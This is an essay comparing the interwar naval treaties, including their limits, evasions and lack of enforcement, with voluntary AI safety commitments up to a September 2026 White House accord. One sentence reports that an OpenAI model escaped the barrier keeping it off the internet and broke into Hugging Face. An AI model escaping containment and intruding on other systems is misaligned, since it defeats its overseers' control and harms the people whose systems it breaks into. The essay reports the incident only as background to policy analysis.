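# The Washington Naval Treaty's evasion record and what it suggests about voluntary AI safety commitments

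## The naval treaties and the AI safety commitments

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922, after a conference of nearly three months. It capped the size and total weight of the largest warships each navy could own, and stayed in force until 31 December 1936. Two later treaties, signed in London in 1930 and 1936, extended some of its rules and replaced others. None of the three treaties created a body of inspectors or set a penalty for governments that broke the limits.

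Since 2023, companies that develop artificial intelligence have made voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges them to make. Like the naval treaties, most of these commitments lack inspectors and penalties. The naval record is useful for judging them because it is long, complete and well documented. Navies spent about fourteen years looking for advantage under limits that nobody policed, and historians have since gone through the archives. The record is also easy to misuse, because the treaties ended by lawful notice but are often remembered as having collapsed after the powers cheated and went unpunished. Comparing the two cases requires knowing fairly exactly what each party promised, since that determines what counts as evasion.

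### The building race and Hughes's offer

The First World War left the American, Japanese and British navies with large unfinished building plans. In 1916 the US Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers. (Battleships carried the heaviest guns and armour; battlecruisers carried similar guns but gave up armour for speed.) The war delayed most of these ships, and the shipyards resumed work on them when it ended. Japan's navy wanted a modern fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and in 1920 parliament voted the money. By 1921 the navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget. Britain, deep in debt and with many ageing ships, ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each in October 1921. Governments used each programme to justify the next, and none of the three could comfortably afford its own.

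Much of the early pressure to stop the naval arms race came from the US Senate, where William Borah of Idaho put forward a resolution in December 1920 for talks with Britain and Japan on halving their naval building. President Warren Harding's administration took up the idea and invited the powers to Washington. When the conference opened on 12 November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes presented a plan to delegates who had expected a speech of welcome. The powers would stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap ships that Hughes listed by name, American ones first. Existing strength would then fix the ratio between the fleets.

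Most of the plan survived the bargaining. Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and settled for 60, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to build up their bases in the western Pacific. Hughes had put a new Japanese battleship, the *Mutsu*, on the scrap list, but Japan refused to give it up and kept it. To restore the balance, the treaty let the United States finish two more ships of the West Virginia class and let Britain build two new ones. Both concessions are in Article II, which the State Department printed in its official record, Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

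### What the 1922 treaty limited

The treaty's main provision capped the total tonnage of each power's capital ships. A separate cap covered aircraft carriers, which were then new and barely tested.

| Power | Capital ships, total tons | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
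| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty set capital-ship tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies, with France and Italy at about 1.67 each. This ratio applied to the fleets as the powers would eventually rebuild them. Until then, each power kept the existing ships that the treaty listed by name, and their tonnages did not match the ratio exactly. Once the agreed new ships were complete, Britain would hold 558,950 tons and America 525,850.

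The treaty also limited individual ships. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore wider than 16 inches, though Britain was allowed to keep the existing *Hood*, at 41,200 tons. No power could start a capital ship until ten years after Hughes's speech, except for the two new British ships and some building that the treaty allowed France and Italy from 1927. This "building holiday" did more than the tonnage limits to stop the race at once, because yards that were building no capital ships had no oversized ones to conceal.

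The carrier rules were looser. A carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons, but each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons and could convert them from ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. Carriers could not mount guns larger than 8 inches. The negotiators classed every carrier existing or under construction in November 1921 as experimental, so a navy could replace it at any age, within its total tonnage limit for carriers.

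The treaty set only two rules for every other kind of warship: it could displace no more than 10,000 tons and, if begun after the treaty, carry no gun above 8 inches. There was no limit on how many such ships a navy could have, because the negotiators could not agree on one. France would not accept a low ceiling on submarines, and Britain would not then accept one on the smaller ships that protected its trade against them. This left navies free to build any number of cruisers, mid-sized warships used for scouting and for guarding or attacking merchant shipping. A cruiser built right up to the two limits came to be known as a treaty cruiser.

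A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight and so changes with what is on board. The delegates therefore set the treaty's limits in *standard displacement*, the weight of the complete ship with crew, guns, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for its boilers). A ton meant 2,240 pounds. Leaving out fuel suited navies that had to cross oceans, because they could carry more of it without giving up guns or armour. It also meant that a "35,000-ton" battleship legally weighed a good deal more than 35,000 tons when it went to sea.

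Under Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to leave their fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific as they were, with no new bases, larger repair yards or stronger coast defences. For the United States this covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutian Islands, but not Hawaii. For Britain it covered Hong Kong and the British islands east of longitude 110° east, with exceptions for Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Singapore lies west of that line, so Britain could still build a base there. Japan's list included the Kurile and Bonin Islands and Formosa, now Taiwan. The clause did much to make the ratio tolerable to Japan, because a fleet loses much of its force far from a dockyard and neither Western navy could prepare a first-class dockyard close to Japan.

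The drafters also included several small rules to block ways around the main limits. A power could not prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. A shipyard in a treaty country could not build an oversized warship for a country outside the treaty, and a power at war could not seize a ship it was building for another country. No party could sell or give a warship to a foreign navy.

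The rules for scrapping were the most detailed. To make a ship incapable of further service, its owner had to remove or destroy the guns, range-finders, ammunition, torpedo tubes, radio and aircraft equipment, and then either the engines or the side armour and conning tower (the armoured post from which officers directed the ship in battle). For the ships that Hughes's bargain condemned outright, the owner had to do this within six months of the treaty coming into force, and then had another year to sink the hull, break it up or turn it into a target. The treaty defined scrapping clearly but appointed no one to inspect the ships.

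### The London treaties of 1930 and 1936

A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to extend the limits to cruisers but failed, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on their number and type. The five Washington powers tried again in London and signed a second treaty on 22 April 1930. The naval reference site NavWeaps has a transcription, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The treaty extended the building holiday to the end of 1936, though France and Italy could still build the replacements that the Washington treaty had allowed them in 1927 and 1929. Britain agreed to dispose of five more capital ships, the United States three, and Japan one, the *Hiei*. Each country could keep one of these as a training ship after removing some of its guns, armour and boilers.

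Several other articles filled gaps. The 1922 definition of an aircraft carrier had covered only ships above 10,000 tons, and the new definition covered carriers of any size. Submarines were limited for the first time, to 2,000 tons and a 5.1-inch gun, though each power could have three larger ones. Very small warships stayed exempt, as did lightly armed ones of up to 2,000 tons that carried no torpedoes and could not exceed twenty knots.

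The largest change was to cap the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the Washington conference had not done. Only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted these caps. For cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches, the United States could have 180,000 tons, Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400, which again gave Japan about 60 per cent of the American figure. Japan got roughly 70 per cent in lighter cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. An escalator clause let any of the three exceed its limits if shipbuilding by an outside power threatened it.

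Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936, and its delegates walked out of the next conference, in London, in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a third treaty on 25 March 1936, without Japan or Italy. It dropped the limits on total tonnage and kept only those on individual ships: 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns for a battleship (16-inch if Japan or Italy stayed out), 23,000 tons for a carrier, and 8,000 tons for a cruiser. In place of ratios, each party promised to announce its building programme every year and to send the others the details of any new ship at least four months before work on it began.

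### Verification and enforcement

*Verification* is finding out whether a party is doing what it promised, and *enforcement* is penalising a party found in breach. People often use the two words interchangeably, but either can exist without the other. An observer may be able to detect a breach, for example, but have no power to punish it.

The naval treaties relied on what each government chose to report for verification. Under Article 10 of the 1930 treaty, according to NavWeaps, a power had one month after laying a ship's keel (the beam along the bottom of the hull, laid at the start of construction) to send the others its type, standard displacement, length, breadth, draught and largest gun. It had to send the same details again within a month of completion. The 1922 treaty required similar notices for capital ships and carriers. The government that built a ship also weighed it, and no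 other party had a right to board it and check.

The treaties had no enforcement mechanism. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain, build more ships of its own where the limits allowed, or give notice and leave. Compliance rested on good faith. Unlike voluntary AI commitments, however, the treaties were binding in international law once ratified, and a government that broke them knew it was acting illegally, even if no tribunal would hear the case.

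### What AI developers have promised

The AI safety commitments have accumulated over three years, and later ones have seldom cancelled earlier ones. They mostly concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

The first set of commitments came from the White House under President Joe Biden. In May 2023 Biden and the vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). In July those four companies, with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, agreed to eight commitments, and eight more companies joined in September. The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack new models to find dangerous behaviour before release ("red-teaming"), and to share what they learned about risks with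 governments and one another. They would guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, develop ways of marking AI-generated material, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

These are promises of effort, and hardly any of them contains a quantity that an outsider could measure. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), also left each company a good deal of discretion, since how it managed risk under every commitment was to depend on the system's capabilities. The companies intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", whereas the naval treaties ran to a set date. State and European laws have only partly met that condition.

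The second layer of commitments came closer to a naval limit. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, and the full list included firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models before training, during training and at release. They also agreed to set thresholds, which are the levels of capability or risk at which a developer's own rules call for safeguards or a halt. If a company could not keep a model's risk below its threshold, it agreed not to develop or release the model.

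That last promise is the closest equivalent in the AI record to the treaty's 35,000-ton limit on capital ships. Five governments negotiated that limit and were all bound by it, whereas the companies at Seoul agreed that there should be limits but each then wrote its own.

The results are *safety frameworks*, in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some were older than the summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul meeting. Their early versions work similarly. The company picks a few areas of severe danger, typically biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can speed up AI research. For each area, it describes a threshold in words, then tests its models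 during development to see how close they are. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further, such as tighter security around the model's weights or filters that block dangerous requests.

Under the version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a model crosses one threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That is a sensible concern, but it is much harder to measure than a ship's displacement in tons. Honest evaluators could disagree about what counts as "meaningful" or how inexperienced the novice should be, while naval architects with the same plans would get nearly the same weight for a ship.

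A safety framework also differs from a treaty in that it is usually one company's promise to the public, while a treaty is an exchange of promises. Japan accepted a smaller fleet because the United States accepted weaker bases. Nobody has given anything in return for a safety framework, so no other party loses its side of a bargain when the company changes the text. The White House and Seoul commitments fall somewhere between the two. Many companies signed the same text on the same day, but Google did not make its promise to test its models conditional on Meta testing its own.

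### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The most prominent recent addition to these commitments dates from 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump met the heads of the leading American AI companies at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The document Trump posted online is called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence"; "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The chief executive signed for each company except OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, signed instead.

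The meeting followed a run of security failures. In the best known of them an OpenAI model had got past the barrier meant to keep it off the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The response was a single page. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, gives the clearest account of its four points:

- Each company should have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, test whether they behave as intended, and stop them from launching cyberattacks.
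- A dedicated team should run those controls.
- An external auditor should check that the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board should oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and see that the company fixes what they uncover.

As Deutscher observes, the companies already did several of these things. None of the four points sets a level of capability at which a company must stop, so the Joint Commitment requires less in that respect than the Seoul text of two years before. But it goes further on outside checks, since six companies have accepted that an outsider should check their declarations, which the naval powers never allowed. The auditor is still a weak kind of inspector, because the company appoints it and its findings go to a committee of the company's own board.

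The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He explained the lack of inspectors by saying that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. For cases where someone uses AI to do harm, he pointed to the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Two signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, described the agreement as a start. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the White House adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The text mentions future "laws or regulations", though Basu calls the reference vague.

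What comes next depends on details that the companies are supposed to settle at regular meetings on standards and best practices. One obvious gap is the lack of rules for auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, November 2026) argues that the accord needs such rules, partly because careful auditors will otherwise lose business to careless ones. An auditor has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the worry is reasonable when clients choose their own auditors.

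Two other arrangements exist alongside the Joint Commitment. The first is a voluntary federal testing scheme under which developers can give the government a new model for up to 30 days before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the scheme covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition, according to a person familiar with the briefing. The second and newest is a British set of ten commitments, the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to them in early December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited the industry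 to talks in Scotland, and their stated aim is a "human-centred approach" to AI.

### Substitution, breach and withdrawal

*Evasion*, in the broad sense, means gaining what an agreement was meant to prevent while remaining a party to it. It takes very different forms, some of them legal.

*Substitution* means competing in something the agreement does not limit. After 1922 the naval powers could not start new battleships, so they ordered 10,000-ton cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. This broke no rule, so an inspector would have had no violation to report.

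*Breach* means doing what the text forbids, whether openly or in secret. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they displaced well over 11,000. An inspector with the right to weigh the ships would have caught the breach.

*Withdrawal* ends the obligation, so it is not evasion, although it may leave the other parties just as badly off. In 1934 Japan gave notice of withdrawal, as the treaty provided, and remained bound for two more years. An AI company can withdraw from a promise in its own safety framework by publishing a new version without it, and the change can take effect the same day unless the company has bound itself to a waiting period.

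## When a promise holds without an enforcer

A party can have a good reason to keep an agreement that nobody enforces, because if it cheats and the others find out, they will stop complying too. No court could fine Japan for an oversized cruiser, but Britain and the United States could respond by building bigger ones of their own.

Game theorists study this reasoning with repeated games, simplified models in which the same parties face the same choice over and over. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, one such game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

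### The condition for restraint

Suppose two rivals have agreed to hold back, and each year each of them either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. Four quantities decide whether cheating pays:

- *b* is what mutual restraint is worth to a party each year, compared with an open race. For a navy in 1922 this was largely the money it saved on battleships.
- *g* is the extra that a party gains each year by cheating in secret while its rival holds back.
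- *q* is the probability, each year, that the rival detects the cheating. Once that happens the agreement is over and both sides race from then on.
- *δ* (delta) is the weight a party gives to next year compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90 per cent of the same benefit now. A party that doubts the agreement will last, or that it will itself survive, has a lower δ.

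A party that cheats for one year gains g. With probability q its rival finds out, and it then loses b in every later year. Those losses are worth δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which adds up to δb/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay as long as the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

g ≤ q × δb/(1 − δ)

If b is positive, both sides can be divided by it:

**g/b ≤ δq/(1 − δ)**

The same inequality applies to a party that plans to cheat every year until someone catches it. This follows from comparing the total it expects from cheating, (b + g)/(1 − δ + δq), with the total from staying honest, b/(1 − δ). The left side of the inequality measures the temptation to cheat relative to the value of the agreement, and the right side is the highest that ratio can be before the agreement fails.

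| Weight on next year (δ) | Chance of detection per year (q) | Largest g/b the agreement can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the parties are patient and take two years on average to catch a cheat. Their agreement survives even if secret cheating is worth four times as much to them as restraint. If detection takes ten years on average, as in the middle row, the agreement fails once g is more than nine-tenths of b. Impatience lowers the limit even more. With δ at 0.5, g could be no larger than b even if detection were certain, because a cheat always keeps the first year's gain.

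Meeting the condition makes lasting restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to race, it makes sense for both to race, however well they can detect violations. The threat to resume the race also has to be believable, but a government that has closed its shipyards and spent the savings may prefer to overlook a small breach.

### How competition weakens a bargain

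Competitive pressure can affect any of the four quantities. It raises g when a small secret lead could decide the contest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers AI agreements verified by devices built into chips, therefore compares agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning. It concludes that verification would probably make an agreement more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead.

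Competition lowers q when it makes the parties more secretive. Having few leading AI companies helps, since each can watch the others fairly closely. But the companies would still have to bear the cost of setting up and verifying each deal, as *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out.

Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a hypothetical pause in AI development between two countries, one of them six months ahead. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and gets away with it. A 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then no higher than the 2.5 from complying. That figure is surprisingly low, but it deters only a government that makes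 the same calculation, and one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

In Gan's model, the computing power available for AI doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later needs less time to reach the leader's frozen position. It needs 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, but only 5.7 if it starts two years in. Monitoring has to become faster and more expensive to keep up, and after about 19 months it costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost would rule out a pause from the start. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. In general, though, a given level of detection is worth less when a technology advances faster.

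Closer rivals also have less time to react. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Pressure can lower δ by making a party care less about later years. This can happen to a start-up that must impress investors this year or close, or to a government that expects a war. A fixed end date has a similar effect as it approaches, since the parties have less future cooperation to lose. The Washington treaty reduced this problem by continuing after 1936 unless a signatory gave two years' notice.

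If a party comes to expect more from an open race than from mutual restraint, b is negative, and no level of detection can make the agreement hold, because being caught would only end an arrangement the party already wants to end. The party has little reason to hide and will leave openly if the rules allow, as Japan did once its leaders had decided that the ratio was worse than no treaty.

Whether b is positive can depend on what a party believes about risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players get 2 points each per round if both develop AI unsafely, and 1 each if both develop it safely. In any single round, b is minus 1 and there is nothing to gain from a deal. But unsafe players also accumulate a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two unsafe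 players 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety is better only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent. A company that puts the risk at 30 per cent would therefore want a deal, but one that puts it at 5 per cent would rather race even if every rival offered to stop.

This argument assumes that the parties exchange promises, but most AI commitments are not exchanges. If Meta catches Google skipping a test, Meta has no promise to Google that it can withdraw. Google's only risk is how customers, employees, journalists and legislators might respond. The repeated-game model therefore predicts that a company will keep such a promise when outsiders can see a failure and care about it. It also predicts that a company is much less likely to follow through on steps that happen entirely inside the company, before release, under pressure from a rival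 that is a few months ahead.

### Whether compliance needs punishment

Many scholars of international law doubt that governments make this sort of calculation very often. In *On Compliance*, the standard statement of this position, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments tend to keep their treaties and rarely violate them deliberately.

"On Compliance" (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) treats the claim that governments generally keep their treaty commitments as a working assumption, because nobody can measure the overall rate of compliance. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The paper's reasons for the assumption are mostly about how governments work. Officials have limited time, so they follow an existing rule unless something important has changed. The treaty usually suits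 their government reasonably well, because the government helped write it. Officials also feel some obligation to obey the law, as most people do.

Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent violations to other causes, the first of which is ambiguity. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited testing "components" of such a system. A legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each planned test against its own detailed rules and found that the items tested were not capable enough to count as components. The unit seems to have applied those rules conscientiously, but the government kept them classified, so no Soviet lawyer could check them. An AI company is in much the same position when its own staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold the company set.

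Limited capacity is another common cause of noncompliance. Four years after governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of the main chemicals. Most of the rest were developing countries that lacked the staff and expertise to do so. Governments may also need time to put new rules into effect.

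On this view, an agreement can survive a good deal of bad behaviour. Most American drivers exceed the speed limit by a little, and the police mostly let them. The Soviet Union committed a much more serious violation when it built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The ABM Treaty required such radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards. The United States complained for years and linked the matter to future arms agreements, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. This case fits poorly with the simple repeated game, in which detection brings back the race, because the response was much milder and the basic bargain survived.

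Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend clearer rules, help for parties that cannot comply, open reporting, and persistent demands that a suspected violator explain itself. They would reserve sanctions for flagrant cases.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is usually high but think this is weak evidence about whether enforcement matters. They compare treaties to the music that school orchestras choose. If a school board cuts rehearsals by three-quarters and the orchestra switches to easier pieces, it may make no more mistakes than before, but this wouldn't show that rehearsals are useless. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid ones they expect to break.

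The important factor, they argue, is a treaty's *depth*, or how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. In terms of the condition above, g rises faster than b as an agreement gets deeper. In their example, two countries would charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent without a deal. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each must threaten to suspend the deal for two periods if the other cheats. Even a threat to end it permanently supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. A shallow agreement may need almost no enforcement, but its success does not show that a deep one could work without enforcement.

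The evidence from arms control is fairly strong. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited American and Soviet missile launchers and bombers, but it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both sides could comply while doing much of what they had already planned. Trade agreements provide similar evidence. When governments agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators automatic unless every member objected. Under the previous system, they had authorised retaliation only once.

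Some arms treaties fit this argument less well. A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles with little provision for enforcement, and later agreements cut conventional forces and long-range nuclear weapons. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This reply is plausible for the agreements of the early 1990s but less so for the 1987 treaty, signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

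They also cite the Washington treaty as an unusually ambitious agreement with unusually bad compliance. This example is weaker than it looks, because one of the most striking violations they cite is the battleship *Yamato*, which Japan began building in 1937, after its treaty obligations had ended. A 1968 study for the US government also found few evasions overall.

Both camps cite the same rule about oil tankers as a success for their view. For over twenty years governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored the limits because nobody could measure what they discharged. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. Compliance was almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasise that officials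 could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Because the rule made violations both easier to see and more expensive, we cannot tell from this case which change led operators to comply.

Downs and colleagues are right that a high compliance rate proves little unless someone also asks how much the agreement demanded. This does not show that every demanding agreement needs penalties, and they concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more compliance than either enforcement or dispute resolution.

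If Chayes and Chayes are right, lapses in AI safety commitments should cluster around vague terms, such as "meaningful" help to a novice, and at companies with few safety staff. Companies should usually correct these lapses when outsiders ask for an explanation. If Downs and colleagues are right, companies should keep promises that require little extra work, such as testing products they would have tested anyway, and start to have trouble when a promise would delay a valuable model. Counting kept promises cannot show which view is right, because both predict that companies will keep most of them. Better evidence comes from commitments that required a company to do something expensive that it would not otherwise have done.

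### When inspection reveals too much

Both camps see value in transparency, yet rivals often refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that refusing is often rational, even for a party with nothing to hide. Inspectors who can tell whether a country is secretly arming will usually also learn other things, including how best to attack it.

In the model, one state might arm and another wants to be sure it does not. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off without an arms race.

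In the model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, if one cheated, the other would respond as soon as it would have without a deal, so neither would lose anything militarily by signing. The table above, where even certain detection can fail, differs mostly in its timing. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods, so a cheat gains very little before the other side reacts.

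Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and by 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes. But the office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam's personal safety, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide weapons work. Washington was trying to overthrow him at the time. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have helped his enemies find him, so he obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

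The naval powers could accept limits on capital ships without admitting inspectors because spies and newspapers could see a battleship under construction, although small excesses in tonnage might escape notice. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly serve military purposes. Britain opposed such inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

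By these criteria, AI looks closer to the interwar air forces than to battleships. A dangerous training run can use the same chips and buildings as an ordinary commercial one, so outsiders would need considerable access to tell them apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that checking only public products would miss systems that a developer uses privately. But access to data centres could expose the model weights, training methods and customers' data they may contain. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that inspectors who came only to check the amount of computing power might learn which security systems protect the site. Gan's estimate of how long a pause could last leaves out this risk, since it includes only the resources spent on monitoring.

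Better design can limit the secrets that inspections expose. For the 1987 missile treaty, American negotiators proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Researchers hope to do something similar for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies more than 20 ways to check compliance and considers how to protect company and state secrets, though much of the technology still needs development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests the simpler step of building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors have less to see.

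Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that AI developers will accept checks that outsiders can make from a distance, or whose results stay private, but will resist close inspection by rivals. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 fits this fairly well, since reporting to the company's own board protects trade secrets but gives competitors almost no assurance. To support a bargain between rivals, an auditor would at least have to tell the other companies whether the audited company was complying.

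An independent monitor who reported only that much could, in principle, remove the trade-off. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to be impartial and to keep everything else secret. Iraq had good reason to doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets, because the CIA had penetrated the UN inspection teams.

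## Competing in what the limits leave out

Inspectors cannot stop substitution, because it breaks no rule. The American and British governments had settled their rivalry in battleships, but the Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and by 1927 the two governments were quarrelling over them.

### The treaty cruiser

Cruisers were easy to leave out in 1921 because nobody was racing to build them. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) points out that most navies had more small warships left over from the war than they could man. The United States was short of modern cruisers because it had built none during the war, but its navy was then mainly concerned with battleships.

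The ceiling the negotiators did agree on, 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, was well above what navies were used to. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) reports that a cruiser normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and that British and American ones had usually carried 6-inch guns. Hughes proposed the higher figures on the advice of the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the US Navy on ship design. American officers admired Britain's Hawkins class, which had 7.5-inch guns and displaced 9,750 tons. Navy planners had already proposed ten American cruisers of 10,000 tons in 1920, so the ceiling did little to restrain American plans.

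Once the treaty was in force, every navy had a reason to build cruisers up to the size limit. The treaty didn't cap their number, so a smaller cruiser saved money but freed no tonnage for others, and it would be at a disadvantage against a rival's full-sized one.

The resulting design had obvious weaknesses. An 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and a 6-inch shell 100, so the larger gun did more damage, but it needed loading machinery and fired more slowly. The General Board also wanted a speed of 35 knots and, because the United States had few bases in the Pacific, a range of 10,000 miles. That left little weight for armour. British engineers had so much trouble with their own 8-inch gun that in 1926 the navy's director of gunnery development half-heartedly suggested abolishing it. Yet from 1922 to 1927, by Hall's count, Britain laid down thirteen 10,000-ton cruisers and one of 8,300 tons,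 all designed for 8-inch guns.

Governments had their own reasons for paying for these ships. In October 1923 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, announced several new cruisers partly to relieve unemployment, and named shipyards that might build them. The Labour government that followed kept five of the eight ordered. Each navy also used the others' plans to justify its own. In 1923 Japan started a programme of four 10,000-ton cruisers and the British naval staff recommended seventeen. The General Board responded by asking for sixteen. Congress was less willing, since many Americans thought the Washington conference had made large naval budgets unnecessary. In 1924 it authorised eight cruisers but did not vote the money to build them.

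Hall takes the position in 1926 from *Brassey's Naval Annual*, a British yearbook:

| Power | Cruisers of all types, built and building | Total tons | 10,000-ton cruisers building | 10,000-ton cruisers authorised or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 63 | 380,670 | 11 | 2 |
| United States | 40 | 334,560 | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 43 | 289,701 | 6 | 4 |

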